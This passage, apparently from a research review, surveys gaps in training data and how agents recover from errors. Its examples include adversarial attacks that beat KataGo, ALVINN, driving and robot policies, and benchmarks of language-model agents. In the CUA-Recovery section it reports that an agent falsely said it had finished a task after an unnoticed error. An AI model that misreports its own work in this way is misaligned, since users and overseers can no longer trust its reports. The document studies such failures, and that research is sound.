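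The table gives each attacker's share of wins, all from cyclic attacks. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that did the research.

| Defending program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defense | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
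| KataGo, December 2023 | Same as above | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A further retrained attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures don't form a trend, because the attackers received different amounts of training. But every defended program had a weakness that a new attacker could find, often with a small fraction of the computation spent on the defense.

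The repeated contest shows most clearly that the difficulty lies in finding the gaps in the training data. KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones, whose games remained in its training data. But the next attacker could win again with a variant of the loop, such as one with a smaller group of stones inside it. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

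The defense gave some protection. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had not played against any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defense. This attacker won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

They also found a weakness unrelated to loops, the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

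KataGo's network receives the repetition rule as input, along with a marker for the moves the rule forbids. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games, but the rule almost never affects the outcome there. The network has probably learned to ignore the rule in these shapes, much as the agent in the T-Maze learned to ignore a signal that its own habits had made redundant.

### Self-play, architecture or both

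The transformer's failure led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play causes the problem, since a program may have no reason to explore such positions when its opponent reasons the same way. They note that a much deeper transformer or another architecture might still solve it.

A network's architecture can affect how often the cyclic attack succeeds, even when the training data is the same. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a purely convolutional network and one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers on the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a loop, 30 times per opening. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

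Neither network had learned from self-play, so the failure doesn't require a blind spot shared by two copies of one program. Loops are also rare in human games, and that may be enough to cause it. The experiment also shows that two networks trained on the same data can differ greatly in positions the data hardly cover, as the two straight-line learners did in the twelve-cell world. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defenses had looked strong until someone trained a new attacker against them.

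### KataGo in 2026

In the interview published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he called the underlying research problem "still unsolved", since some configuration will always combine the factors in a way that defeats the network.

KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (July 2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. The following month, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *go lives* that Shin had not used the known attacks and that the most obvious ones no longer work. Morse believes that many others exist. He pointed out that the loop became famous partly because it is easy to understand, and that the remaining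 errors need not be as simple.

KataGo's self-play training switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones, but they still learn through self-play, and using a transformer did not by itself protect the program that Tseng and colleagues built.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Developers of self-driving vehicles had a similar data problem about thirty years before the attacks on KataGo. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van using 30-by-32-pixel camera images. ALVINN learned by behavior cloning from a human driver, without rewards, and a few minutes of driving could train it for a particular kind of road.

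Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes two gaps in these data. First, a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the data contain no examples of steering back from the edge. If ALVINN then drifted to one side, its camera images would be unlike any it had been trained on. Ross and Bagnell later formalized this danger in a bound on compounding errors. Second, if training ended with a long straight stretch, the network would receive only similar images and lose its ability to take bends.

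Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It turned each camera image into 14 more, shifted and rotated to show the road as it would look from slightly different positions. The driver could have swerved on purpose and recorded only the recovery, but doing this often enough would have been tedious, and dangerous in traffic.

Geometry gave the correct steering direction for each new image. Suppose the driver is steering toward a point 20 meters straight ahead, and the software shifts the view as if the van were half a meter further to the right. To reach the same point, the van should now follow a gentle arc to the left with a radius of about 20² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 400 meters.

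Pomerleau dealt with the second gap by keeping a buffer of 200 images. Each camera image added 15 new ones, including shifted copies, so a simple queue would have lost all its older contents after 14 camera images. ALVINN instead dropped images so that the average steering direction of the rest stayed straight ahead, so a long left bend couldn't fill the buffer with left turns. On a straight road, the shifted copies supplied corrections in both directions.

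This worked because the missing states were easy to predict and draw. Moving an image sideways can simulate a small position error on an empty road, but not an awkward encounter with another car, because the other driver would react.

### Training a driving policy on its own mistakes

Developers can now let the policy make mistakes in a simulator. In *open-loop* training, the policy learns to predict what a human did in recorded situations. In *closed-loop* training, it controls the simulated car, so its errors lead it into new states.

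More human driving data did not remove the need for such states. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy on about 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that plain imitation was not enough. Their remedy was similar to Pomerleau's in that they displaced the car in recorded trajectories and added a smooth path back. They also penalized collisions and leaving the road.

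Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of urban driving with closed-loop reinforcement learning in simulation, using simple rewards for safety. They sorted the test situations by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult ones, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%.

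One would expect that pattern if poor coverage caused many of the failures. It is not conclusive evidence, because reinforcement learning also penalized collisions directly, while imitation penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether they are fatal or harmless.

Closed-loop training can also work without human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy entirely through self-play over 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving. The policy beat earlier methods on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

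An average over ordinary encounters is a more relevant measure for most traffic than for KataGo under attack, because road users rarely look for a maneuver that makes a particular program crash. But KataGo's average was also excellent, and it didn't reveal the program's trouble with loops. A simulator also limits the data, since a policy can't learn from road conditions or behavior that the simulator never produces.

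### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Trial and error on a physical robot takes time, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Many robot policies therefore start from human demonstrations, as ALVINN did. A skilled operator seldom drops the object or misses the slot, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after either mistake.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Christopher Agia's Stanford dissertation, describes two monitors that detect failures during use without needing examples of failure. The first detects erratic behavior. Robot policies often plan several actions at a time and replan before finishing them, so the monitor can compare the overlapping parts of successive plans and raise an alarm if they disagree. The second uses a vision-language model to check the robot's progress, and detects when the robot moves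 smoothly but gets no closer to finishing its task.

The dissertation also uses *influence functions* to trace successes and failures to individual demonstrations. These functions estimate how a policy's performance would change if a given demonstration counted for more or less in training. They can identify recordings that taught the robot a false correlation or an unreliable strategy. This gets closer to a cause than a failure rate does, but the method can only rank recorded demonstrations, so it cannot identify the cause when a robot fails because nobody demonstrated a recovery.

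A robot that practices the task itself will run into those missing situations. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting computer parts and assembling furniture. The robot started with a few demonstrations and made its own attempts while a person watched and took over briefly when it got into trouble. The algorithm learned from both the attempts and the corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the physical robot, the policies succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained by imitation and finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

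Part of this gain arises because reinforcement learning with a discount factor rewards the robot for finishing sooner, while imitation copies the operator's pace. That part is unrelated to unfamiliar states.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the same idea to a much larger, general-purpose policy in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its training combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators. A value network estimated how close each attempt was to success, and the policy learned which actions had brought the robot closer and which had set it back. When the robot worked on its own, the policy produced the kind of actions that had brought it closer. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly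 halved the failure rate.

Both projects mixed the robot's attempts with human corrections, so their headline results don't show how much the attempts or the corrections would achieve alone. The corrections resemble DAgger, while the attempts show what happens when the robot tries to recover by itself, which corrections can't. The reported gains are also averages over normal runs of each task. A relay test like the one for simulated robots would measure recovery more directly.

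## Language-model agents after a mistake

The robots in the last section learned to recover by making their own attempts, and developers now train language models in much the same way. On each turn, a language-model agent writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search or a command, and the tool's output joins the conversation before the next turn. The state is the whole history of messages, tool calls and results, along with any files or databases the agent has changed.

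A wrong step stays in that history. Suppose an agent opens last year's price list instead of this year's and copies a figure into a spreadsheet. Every later turn starts from a history that contains the wrong figure, and successful training runs rarely contain such histories. (The model does have some preparation, because the text it first learned from includes people noticing and fixing mistakes.)

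Histories that contain errors are common. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made errors in 79% of its runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another, and later corrected only about 19% of the erroneous steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an empirical study of long runs, cites experiments in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history.

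In the study's simple model of a long run, a run that contains an error has, at each step, probability r of returning to normal and probability b of failing for good. An error is therefore fatal with probability b/(r + b). If r and b are both 2%, half of all errors are fatal. Raising r to 18% while b stays at 2% reduces that to one in ten.

Recovering from only some errors may do little to help an agent complete its task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so recovery may not account for all of the higher completion rate in fully recovered runs.

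### What reinforcement learning does to recovery

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models better or worse at handling mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on tasks that take many turns, including calling tools, revising programs, querying databases and crossing a frozen lake on a grid. Their main algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times (16 here) and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

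The most direct test used 191 histories containing tool-call errors from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. The RL-trained model had produced 91 of them, and the base model, which is the same model before RL training, had produced 100. Each model then took one action from every history. The RL-trained model corrected the error in 79 histories (41.4%) and the base model in 52 (27.2%). Because both models started from the same histories, the gap can't come from one model getting into easier situations.

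One action per history is a small sample, but two larger experiments with Qwen3-4B gave similar results. Zhu and colleagues created errors on the frozen lake by making a random move that lengthened the route to the goal. In the programming task, they used a smaller model to damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. They compared 16 actions from each model in every state, then let both models continue to the end.

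| | Frozen lake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the RL-trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states where the RL-trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Base model's success from error states | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| RL-trained model's success from error states | 51.3% | 38.5% |

So training improved recovery without improving the typical step. This suggests that training doesn't always steadily remove everything off the best path from the data. The agents in the T-Maze soon stopped making mistakes, so their data no longer included the consequences of mistakes, but a language model on a hard task keeps making mistakes throughout training. Some of those runs succeed anyway, and GRPO reinforces the whole run, including the steps that corrected the mistakes. Like DAgger, this trains the model on states that its own errors create, but it doesn't need an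 expert to supply the answers.

If that explanation is correct, the benefit could fade once a model rarely makes mistakes. These models were far from that point. After GRPO, Qwen3-4B solved 59% of the programming tasks, even with eight attempts at each.

The trained models also came to rely on retries. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B solved more of the programming tasks when it had all its turns (66.5%, up from 56.8%), but fewer when it had a quarter of them (31.5%, down from 42.8%). Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by varying the turn limit during training and telling the model what it was. That version solved 45.5% under the tight limit and 66.8% under the full one. A model that relies on retries is a poor choice for work where a mistake can't be undone, such as a bank transfer.

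### Errors with and without a message

A failed tool call usually produces an error message, but the agent still has to find another way to do the task. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 830 questions that an agent answers by searching a library of 4,450 functions. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. When the agent tries one solution, the benchmark disables a function that solution needs and notifies the agent, but another solution still works.

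| Model | Accuracy without the failure | Accuracy with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

The agents had made no mistake here, so the benchmark tests only whether they can change plans. Much of the difficulty lay in finding the alternative. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen 2.5 had only the three necessary functions to choose from, disabling one lowered its accuracy only slightly. Larger models scored higher overall but lost about as much accuracy. All of these models are now old, and the benchmark excluded the reasoning models available at the time because of their cost.

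Agents have more trouble with mistakes that produce no error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at long procedures where they got no signal that they had skipped a step.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden errors in computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. In one run, the agent Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. Across the failures the researchers labeled, the median delay between an error and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps.

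They built the test as follows:

1. They chained existing computer tasks into longer workflows, typically of three tasks, and recorded the correct value at every step.
2. Six agents attempted the workflows. For each failed run, the researchers compared the agent's steps with the correct values to find the root cause, the earliest uncorrected action that made the run fail.
3. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each history contained only one.
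4. They replayed the run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error. An agent took over there with the history as its own, no warning, and up to 100 more steps.

This resembles relay evaluation, except that in the main test each agent resumed its own failed runs. The table shows the share of states from which an agent completed the task in at least one of three tries.

| Steps since the error | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
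|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far below the agents' scores on the original tasks, where GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% from a clean start and Kimi-K3 completed 66.9%. Some of the gap must reflect task difficulty, because the workflows are longer than the original tasks and every state comes from a workflow that the same agent had already failed. The success rate on fresh attempts at the same workflows would be a better baseline.

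Recovery doesn't decline steadily with delay. All four agents that still had any successes at 20 steps did worse at 25, when the screenshot of the error was no longer among the 20 the agent could see. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent may then see that something is wrong but be unable to work out how it happened. The results at different delays aren't fully comparable, because only errors that stay hidden long enough can supply the later states, and the number of states falls from 602 to 231. Some percentages are probably also based on only a few cases. Claude's 7.7%, for instance, would match one success in 13.

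Agents usually missed the error, recognizing a problem in the earlier work 8% to 44% of the time, depending on the agent and the delay. Averaged over the six agents, runs succeeded only slightly more often when the agent had noticed a problem (15.6%) than when it hadn't (12.2%). Agents that noticed a problem often left the wrong data in place, or corrected it without fixing everything that depended on it.

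### Recovery examples against successful examples

Hu and colleagues then trained one of the weaker agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of recovery. For each example, they let the same model continue from an erroneous state with a hint about which step was wrong. If it kept failing, they added the conflicting evidence, then the affected data, and as a last resort let a stronger model try. They kept only continuations that completed the task and removed the hints before training, so the model had to learn to find the error without them.

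As a control, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

| Training data | Noticed the error | Completed the task after an error | Completed original tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

The amount of data was the same, so the difference must come from what the examples contained. Successful runs taught the model almost nothing about repairing its errors. The recovery examples helped more than successful runs even when the model started with no mistake to repair, presumably because it makes mistakes in ordinary runs too. The model still rarely recovered fully, although it completed more of each task than before.

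The trained model also took over other agents' failed runs. Right after the error, it completed 16.6% of Kimi-K3's cases, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself, but after 20 steps Kimi-K3 completed more, 23.1% compared with 15.2%. Part of the early advantage may come from switching agents rather than from training, since an agent that has just misread a screen may well misread it again.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect for simulated tool failures. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters recovered from 32.8% of them after training on successful runs only, and from 89.7% with the full *PALADIN* system. The full system also looks up similar failures while the agent is running, and without that lookup the rate was 61.4%. The evidence is weaker than that from *CUA-Recovery* because GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded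 the results.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Reinforcement learning can reward a recovery only if the model happens to make one. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes that models failed to recover from in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores where a program can compute the shortest way to finish from any state. The paper calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it lengthens the shortest way to finish or makes the task impossible. Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 59% contained a pivotal mistake. The first typically came 8 to 12 turns into a 30-turn run, and the models then wasted the remaining turns.

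They replayed 72 of Qwen3-8B's failures from the first pivotal mistake, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The model chose again at the same turn | 7% |
| The program supplied the best action at one later turn | 17% |
| The program supplied the best action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake stayed, and the program supplied the best action for the next two turns | 58% |

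The last row shows that most of these states were recoverable. On average, two good moves after the mistake helped nearly as much as avoiding it. After those two moves, the model finished the task by itself in more than half of the replays.

Standard *on-policy distillation* did little to teach the model those moves. In this method, the model makes its own attempts and a teacher scores every word, so the model trains on states that its own errors create. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The model had learned to avoid the wrong action, but it still gave the best action a probability below 1% at each of these turns. Even at 1%, a group of eight attempts would include that action less than 8% of the time. The agent in the twelve-cell world had the same problem with cell C, which it almost never reached by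 chance.

PivotOPD adds supervision at these points. Most environments have no program that can compute the best action, so a teacher model, usually a larger one, reads each finished run and its outcome. It selects turns where the agent may have gone wrong and suggests a better action for each. If the agent did something else, the method treats the turn as pivotal. On ALFWorld, the teacher located the true pivotal mistake to within one turn in 78% of failed runs.

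The method then trains the model in two ways, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning:

- *Prevention*: a frozen copy of the model gets the better action as a hint and rescores what the model actually wrote. Training moves the model toward the words that the hint makes more likely.
- *Recovery*: the mistake stays in the history, and the teacher names a good next action. The frozen copy writes a response with this hint, and the model learns to write it without the hint. The model therefore gets examples of recoveries it would almost never have sampled.

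PivotOPD completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 68.2% for the best of 13 other methods and 42.7% for GRPO. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it raised another model's score by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation.

To measure recovery, He and colleagues put trained models back into the 72 histories that ended in a pivotal mistake. The PivotOPD model recovered about nine times as often as the untrained one, and its recovery rate was 26.9 points higher than that of a model trained only on prevention. On ordinary ALFWorld tasks, however, a prevention-only version of the 1.7B model, with extra weight on prevention, reached 72.5%, just 1.2 points below the full method. Models that seldom make the mistake have little need to recover from it, so their ordinary success rates can be similar even when their recovery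 rates differ greatly. Recovery training made a much larger difference on WebShop, a simulated online store, where it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

### Does training narrow what a model samples?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a language model lose solutions it used to find. They measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts solves a problem. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained on problems with checkable answers beat their base models at k = 1 but fell behind by k = 256. Many took this to mean that training only concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had.

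Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while lowering its success rate over ten. Suppose strategy A solves 80 of 100 problems and strategy B solves the other 20. A base model that chooses each strategy half the time solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and practically all of them within ten. If training makes the model choose A 99% of the time, it solves about 79% on the first attempt but only about 82% within ten.

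Liu (2026) proved a general version in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, every gain in average first-attempt success lowers the chance of solving some problem. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, the base model must have a higher success rate than the trained model when each gets many attempts per problem (large k). The proof assumes that training only shifts probability among strategies the base model already has, so it doesn't show whether real training can create new ones. The conclusion fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

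Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models under their usual length limits. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result did not survive a correction for testing several models. Length limits distort the comparison because base models write longer answers and reach the limit more often. However, some of these tests had little power to detect a small loss, so they don't rule one out.

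With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell below their base model at between 11 and 63 attempts. The results did not establish a loss for two larger models with 7 billion parameters. In separate training runs with another small model, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

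Yang traced the losses to a small minority of problems. The base model solved two particular problems equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first 105 times and never solved the second. Performance on hard problems improved on average, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed most of these when Yang started it partway through a correct solution. This resembles the tests that put a trained agent into a good state off its usual path, where the agent also often couldn't continue.

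Other results support the view that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents outperformed the base models at up to 128 attempts.

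Training may help more on long tasks because gains in the reliability of each action compound. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agent's individual actions were plausible under the base model, but that the base model was much less likely to produce whole runs like the agent's. If a task needs 20 right actions in a row and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per action, it succeeds about once in eight. Training that only makes existing actions more reliable can therefore let an agent solve tasks that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

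Many developers also watch *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. But entropy should fall as a model gets better at a task, so *Long-MDR* (2026) treats a sustained fall as a problem only if the reward has also stopped rising. In that case, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with a stronger incentive for variety.

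Entropy can also fail to reveal a loss of variety. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned from a copy of itself. The model's first-attempt success rate rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its success rate within 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Its entropy was higher than that of a GRPO-trained model, even though its solutions were less varied.

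## Trials of remedies

Some remedies add the missing situations to the training data. Training a language model on examples of recovery does this, as do large replay buffers, random actions, random openings and Self-Trajectory Augmentation for game-playing agents and simulated robots, though with mixed results. Other trials have tested better ways to gather broad data, and some have shown that choosing the data poorly creates a new gap. Other remedies leave the gaps in place and change what the agent does when it reaches one. The agent can try to return to familiar states, as in *Recovery RL*, or hand control to someone else.

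### Keeping diverse data in the buffer

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether broader training data help an agent handle new starting points. They trained DQN in a small world of four rooms joined by doorways, where the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal. The 40 training tasks differed in the doorways, the goal, and the agent's starting position and direction.

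The buffer was large enough to keep all 500,000 steps of training. The five conditions differed in how quickly the share of random moves fell from 100% to 1%. The share fell steadily over the first 50,000 steps in the shortest schedule, over all 500,000 in the longest, and over intermediate periods in the other three. The shortest schedule produces about 30,000 random moves and the longest about 250,000.

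The experiment used 100 runs per condition and two test sets of 40 tasks. One set kept the training doorways and goals and changed only the agent's starting position and direction, so the agent could have reached these states during training. The other also changed the doorways to layouts absent from training, which made every state in it unreachable during training.

Longer exploration hardly affected scores in the training tasks, but it improved scores on both test sets, reachable starts and new layouts. The gain on reachable starts is unsurprising, because an agent that acts well in more of the reachable states will act well from more of these starts. The gain in new layouts needs another explanation, because the agent could not have reached those states in the training tasks, however long it explored.

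Broader training data seems to help because of the features the network learns from it. Weltevrede and colleagues froze most of a trained network, replaced the rest with a single new layer, and trained only that layer, using narrow data from the usual paths. The network soon did about as well as before in both training and tests, and networks originally trained on broader data kept their advantage. The frozen layers must already have contained features that are useful in states off the usual paths.

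Even with all the old data kept, test scores began to fall after 500,000 steps when training continued to a million, because data from the settled policy made up a growing share of each batch. Scores kept improving if the algorithm sampled each distinct state-action pair in the buffer equally often, regardless of how many times it had occurred. This is easy in a small gridworld, but would be the same as ordinary sampling in a world where hardly any state occurs twice.

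### A maze where color gives away the answer

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a small maze to explain how visiting reachable states can help an agent in unreachable ones. The maze is a cross with the goal at its center. The agent starts at one of the four ends and can move to the center or to a neighboring end. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting end and background color.

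Suppose the colors are red, blue, yellow and gray. The table gives the best action in each of the 16 reachable states, with the starting states in bold.

| Background | At the top | At the right | At the bottom | At the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **down** | left | up | right |
| Blue | down | **left** | up | right |
| Yellow | down | left | **up** | right |
| Gray | down | left | up | **right** |

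An agent that always makes the best move goes straight to the goal, so it acts only in the bold states. In those states, color predicts the best action perfectly, so a network that has learned "red means down" makes no errors in training. Across all 16 states, each color occurs once with each action, so choosing actions by color is right only a quarter of the time, while choosing them by position is always right.

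The test used a white background, which appeared in none of the training tasks. Over 100 seeds, standard PPO solved the training tasks perfectly but did not generalize to the white background. PPO agents that also trained from the other reachable states did much better.

The false link between color and action is a case of policy confounding, because it exists only while the agent follows the best path. Weltevrede and colleagues compare the extra states to data augmentation in image recognition, where developers train a network on altered copies of a picture so it learns to ignore the changes. But exploration can't remove a false link that holds in every reachable state. The goal is at the center in all four tasks, so training on all 16 states still wouldn't teach an agent to look for it anywhere else.

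### Exploring before the episode starts

Weltevrede and colleagues added a small fraction of random transitions to the replay buffer of a DQN agent in a four-room world. The agent scored slightly better in new tasks and about the same in training tasks, but its value estimates became less accurate on average across all states in the training tasks.

This is the extrapolation error that also affects offline agents. If an agent in the twelve-cell world makes a random move from B up to C but has never gone down from C, the target for that move contains a guess about the value of going down. If the agent had gone on from C to the goal, the later moves would have corrected the guess.

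Their remedy, *Explore-Go*, makes the explored state the start of an episode:

1. At the beginning of each training episode, draw a number k between 0 and a maximum K.
2. For k steps, follow a policy that ignores the task's reward and tries to reach new states.
3. Treat the state where the agent ends up as the start of the episode, and let the agent learn the task from there.
4. Leave the first k steps out of the agent's training data. (They can still train the exploring policy.)

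The agent then practices getting from the explored state to the goal, so its value estimates along the way reflect what its own policy achieves. This resembles the restarts in Self-Trajectory Augmentation, but the agent reaches each new starting point by acting in the environment, so the method doesn't require restoring a saved state. It also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because the current policy collects all the data it learns from.

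In the four-room world, agents trained on 200 tasks and were then tested on 200 unreachable ones. Over 20 seeds, Explore-Go improved test scores with both DQN and PPO, although learning was slower and PPO's training scores were lower. The comparison counted the exploratory steps, so the Explore-Go agents achieved these test scores after learning from less data.

Two methods that only increased exploration did worse than Explore-Go in new tasks. One ran several copies of a DQN agent that explored to different degrees throughout training. It tried more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go did, but its value estimates were much less accurate for most of training. The other gave standard DQN 50 times its usual exploration bonus, which made the data more diverse but did not make the value estimates more accurate.

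The method also raised test scores in simulated control tasks and in a first-person maze based on the game Doom.

Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, because Explore-Go changes both at once. A cleaner test would train two agents on the same states and make only one agent's targets less accurate. Most of the tasks also involve reaching a particular place or position, and none was chosen for being hard to explore. It is still unknown how well the method works when useful states are hard to find, or which way of exploring is best for it.

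### Giving weight to rarely reached goals

An agent that has to reach many goals gets most of its practice with the easy ones. *Contrastive reinforcement learning* trains a network to score how likely the agent is to reach a given goal after a given state and action. The network learns from matched pairs, whose goal is a later state from the same run, and mismatched pairs, whose goal comes from a different run. States further ahead are less likely to be picked as goals in the matched pairs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps ahead is about 37% as likely to be picked as the next state.

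Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA*, add another state from later in the same run, usually one near the end. If x is the state and action, v the original later state and w the added one, the method relies on the identity

I(x; v) = I(x; v, w) − I(x; w | v)

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. The first term on the right is what v and w together reveal about x, and the second is what w reveals beyond v. Subtracting the second term keeps the original aim of the training while still letting the added state influence what the network learns.

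The added states all come from recorded runs, so ViSA gives rare states more weight but can't supply any that the agent has never visited. In six simulated tasks with a robot arm or a three-fingered hand, ViSA generally matched or beat the earlier method, and it was clearly better in the harder versions. When a physical hand had to turn a valve to a chosen angle, ViSA's success rate settled at around 60%, about 1.5 times that of the earlier method. The simulated results are averages over only three runs.

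When Nakamura and colleagues drew the added states at random from the whole buffer, or left out the subtraction, the results were worse than with no added states. They chose the distribution of added states by hand and note that it depends on the task.

### Covering the world before there is a reward

An agent can also explore before anyone gives it a task. Many methods do this by rewarding novelty, which fades as the agent revisits a place. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* reports that several of these methods collected diverse data because they visited different regions over the course of training, but their policies at any one time often concentrated on a single region.

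The paper's own method, ROVER, evaluates the policy by its visitation distribution, d^π. With finitely many states, it minimizes the sum of d^π(s)² over all states s, which is the chance that two states drawn independently from this distribution are the same. With 100 states, the sum is 0.01 if the agent spends equal time in each, and about 0.25 if it spends half its time in one state and divides the rest equally among the others.

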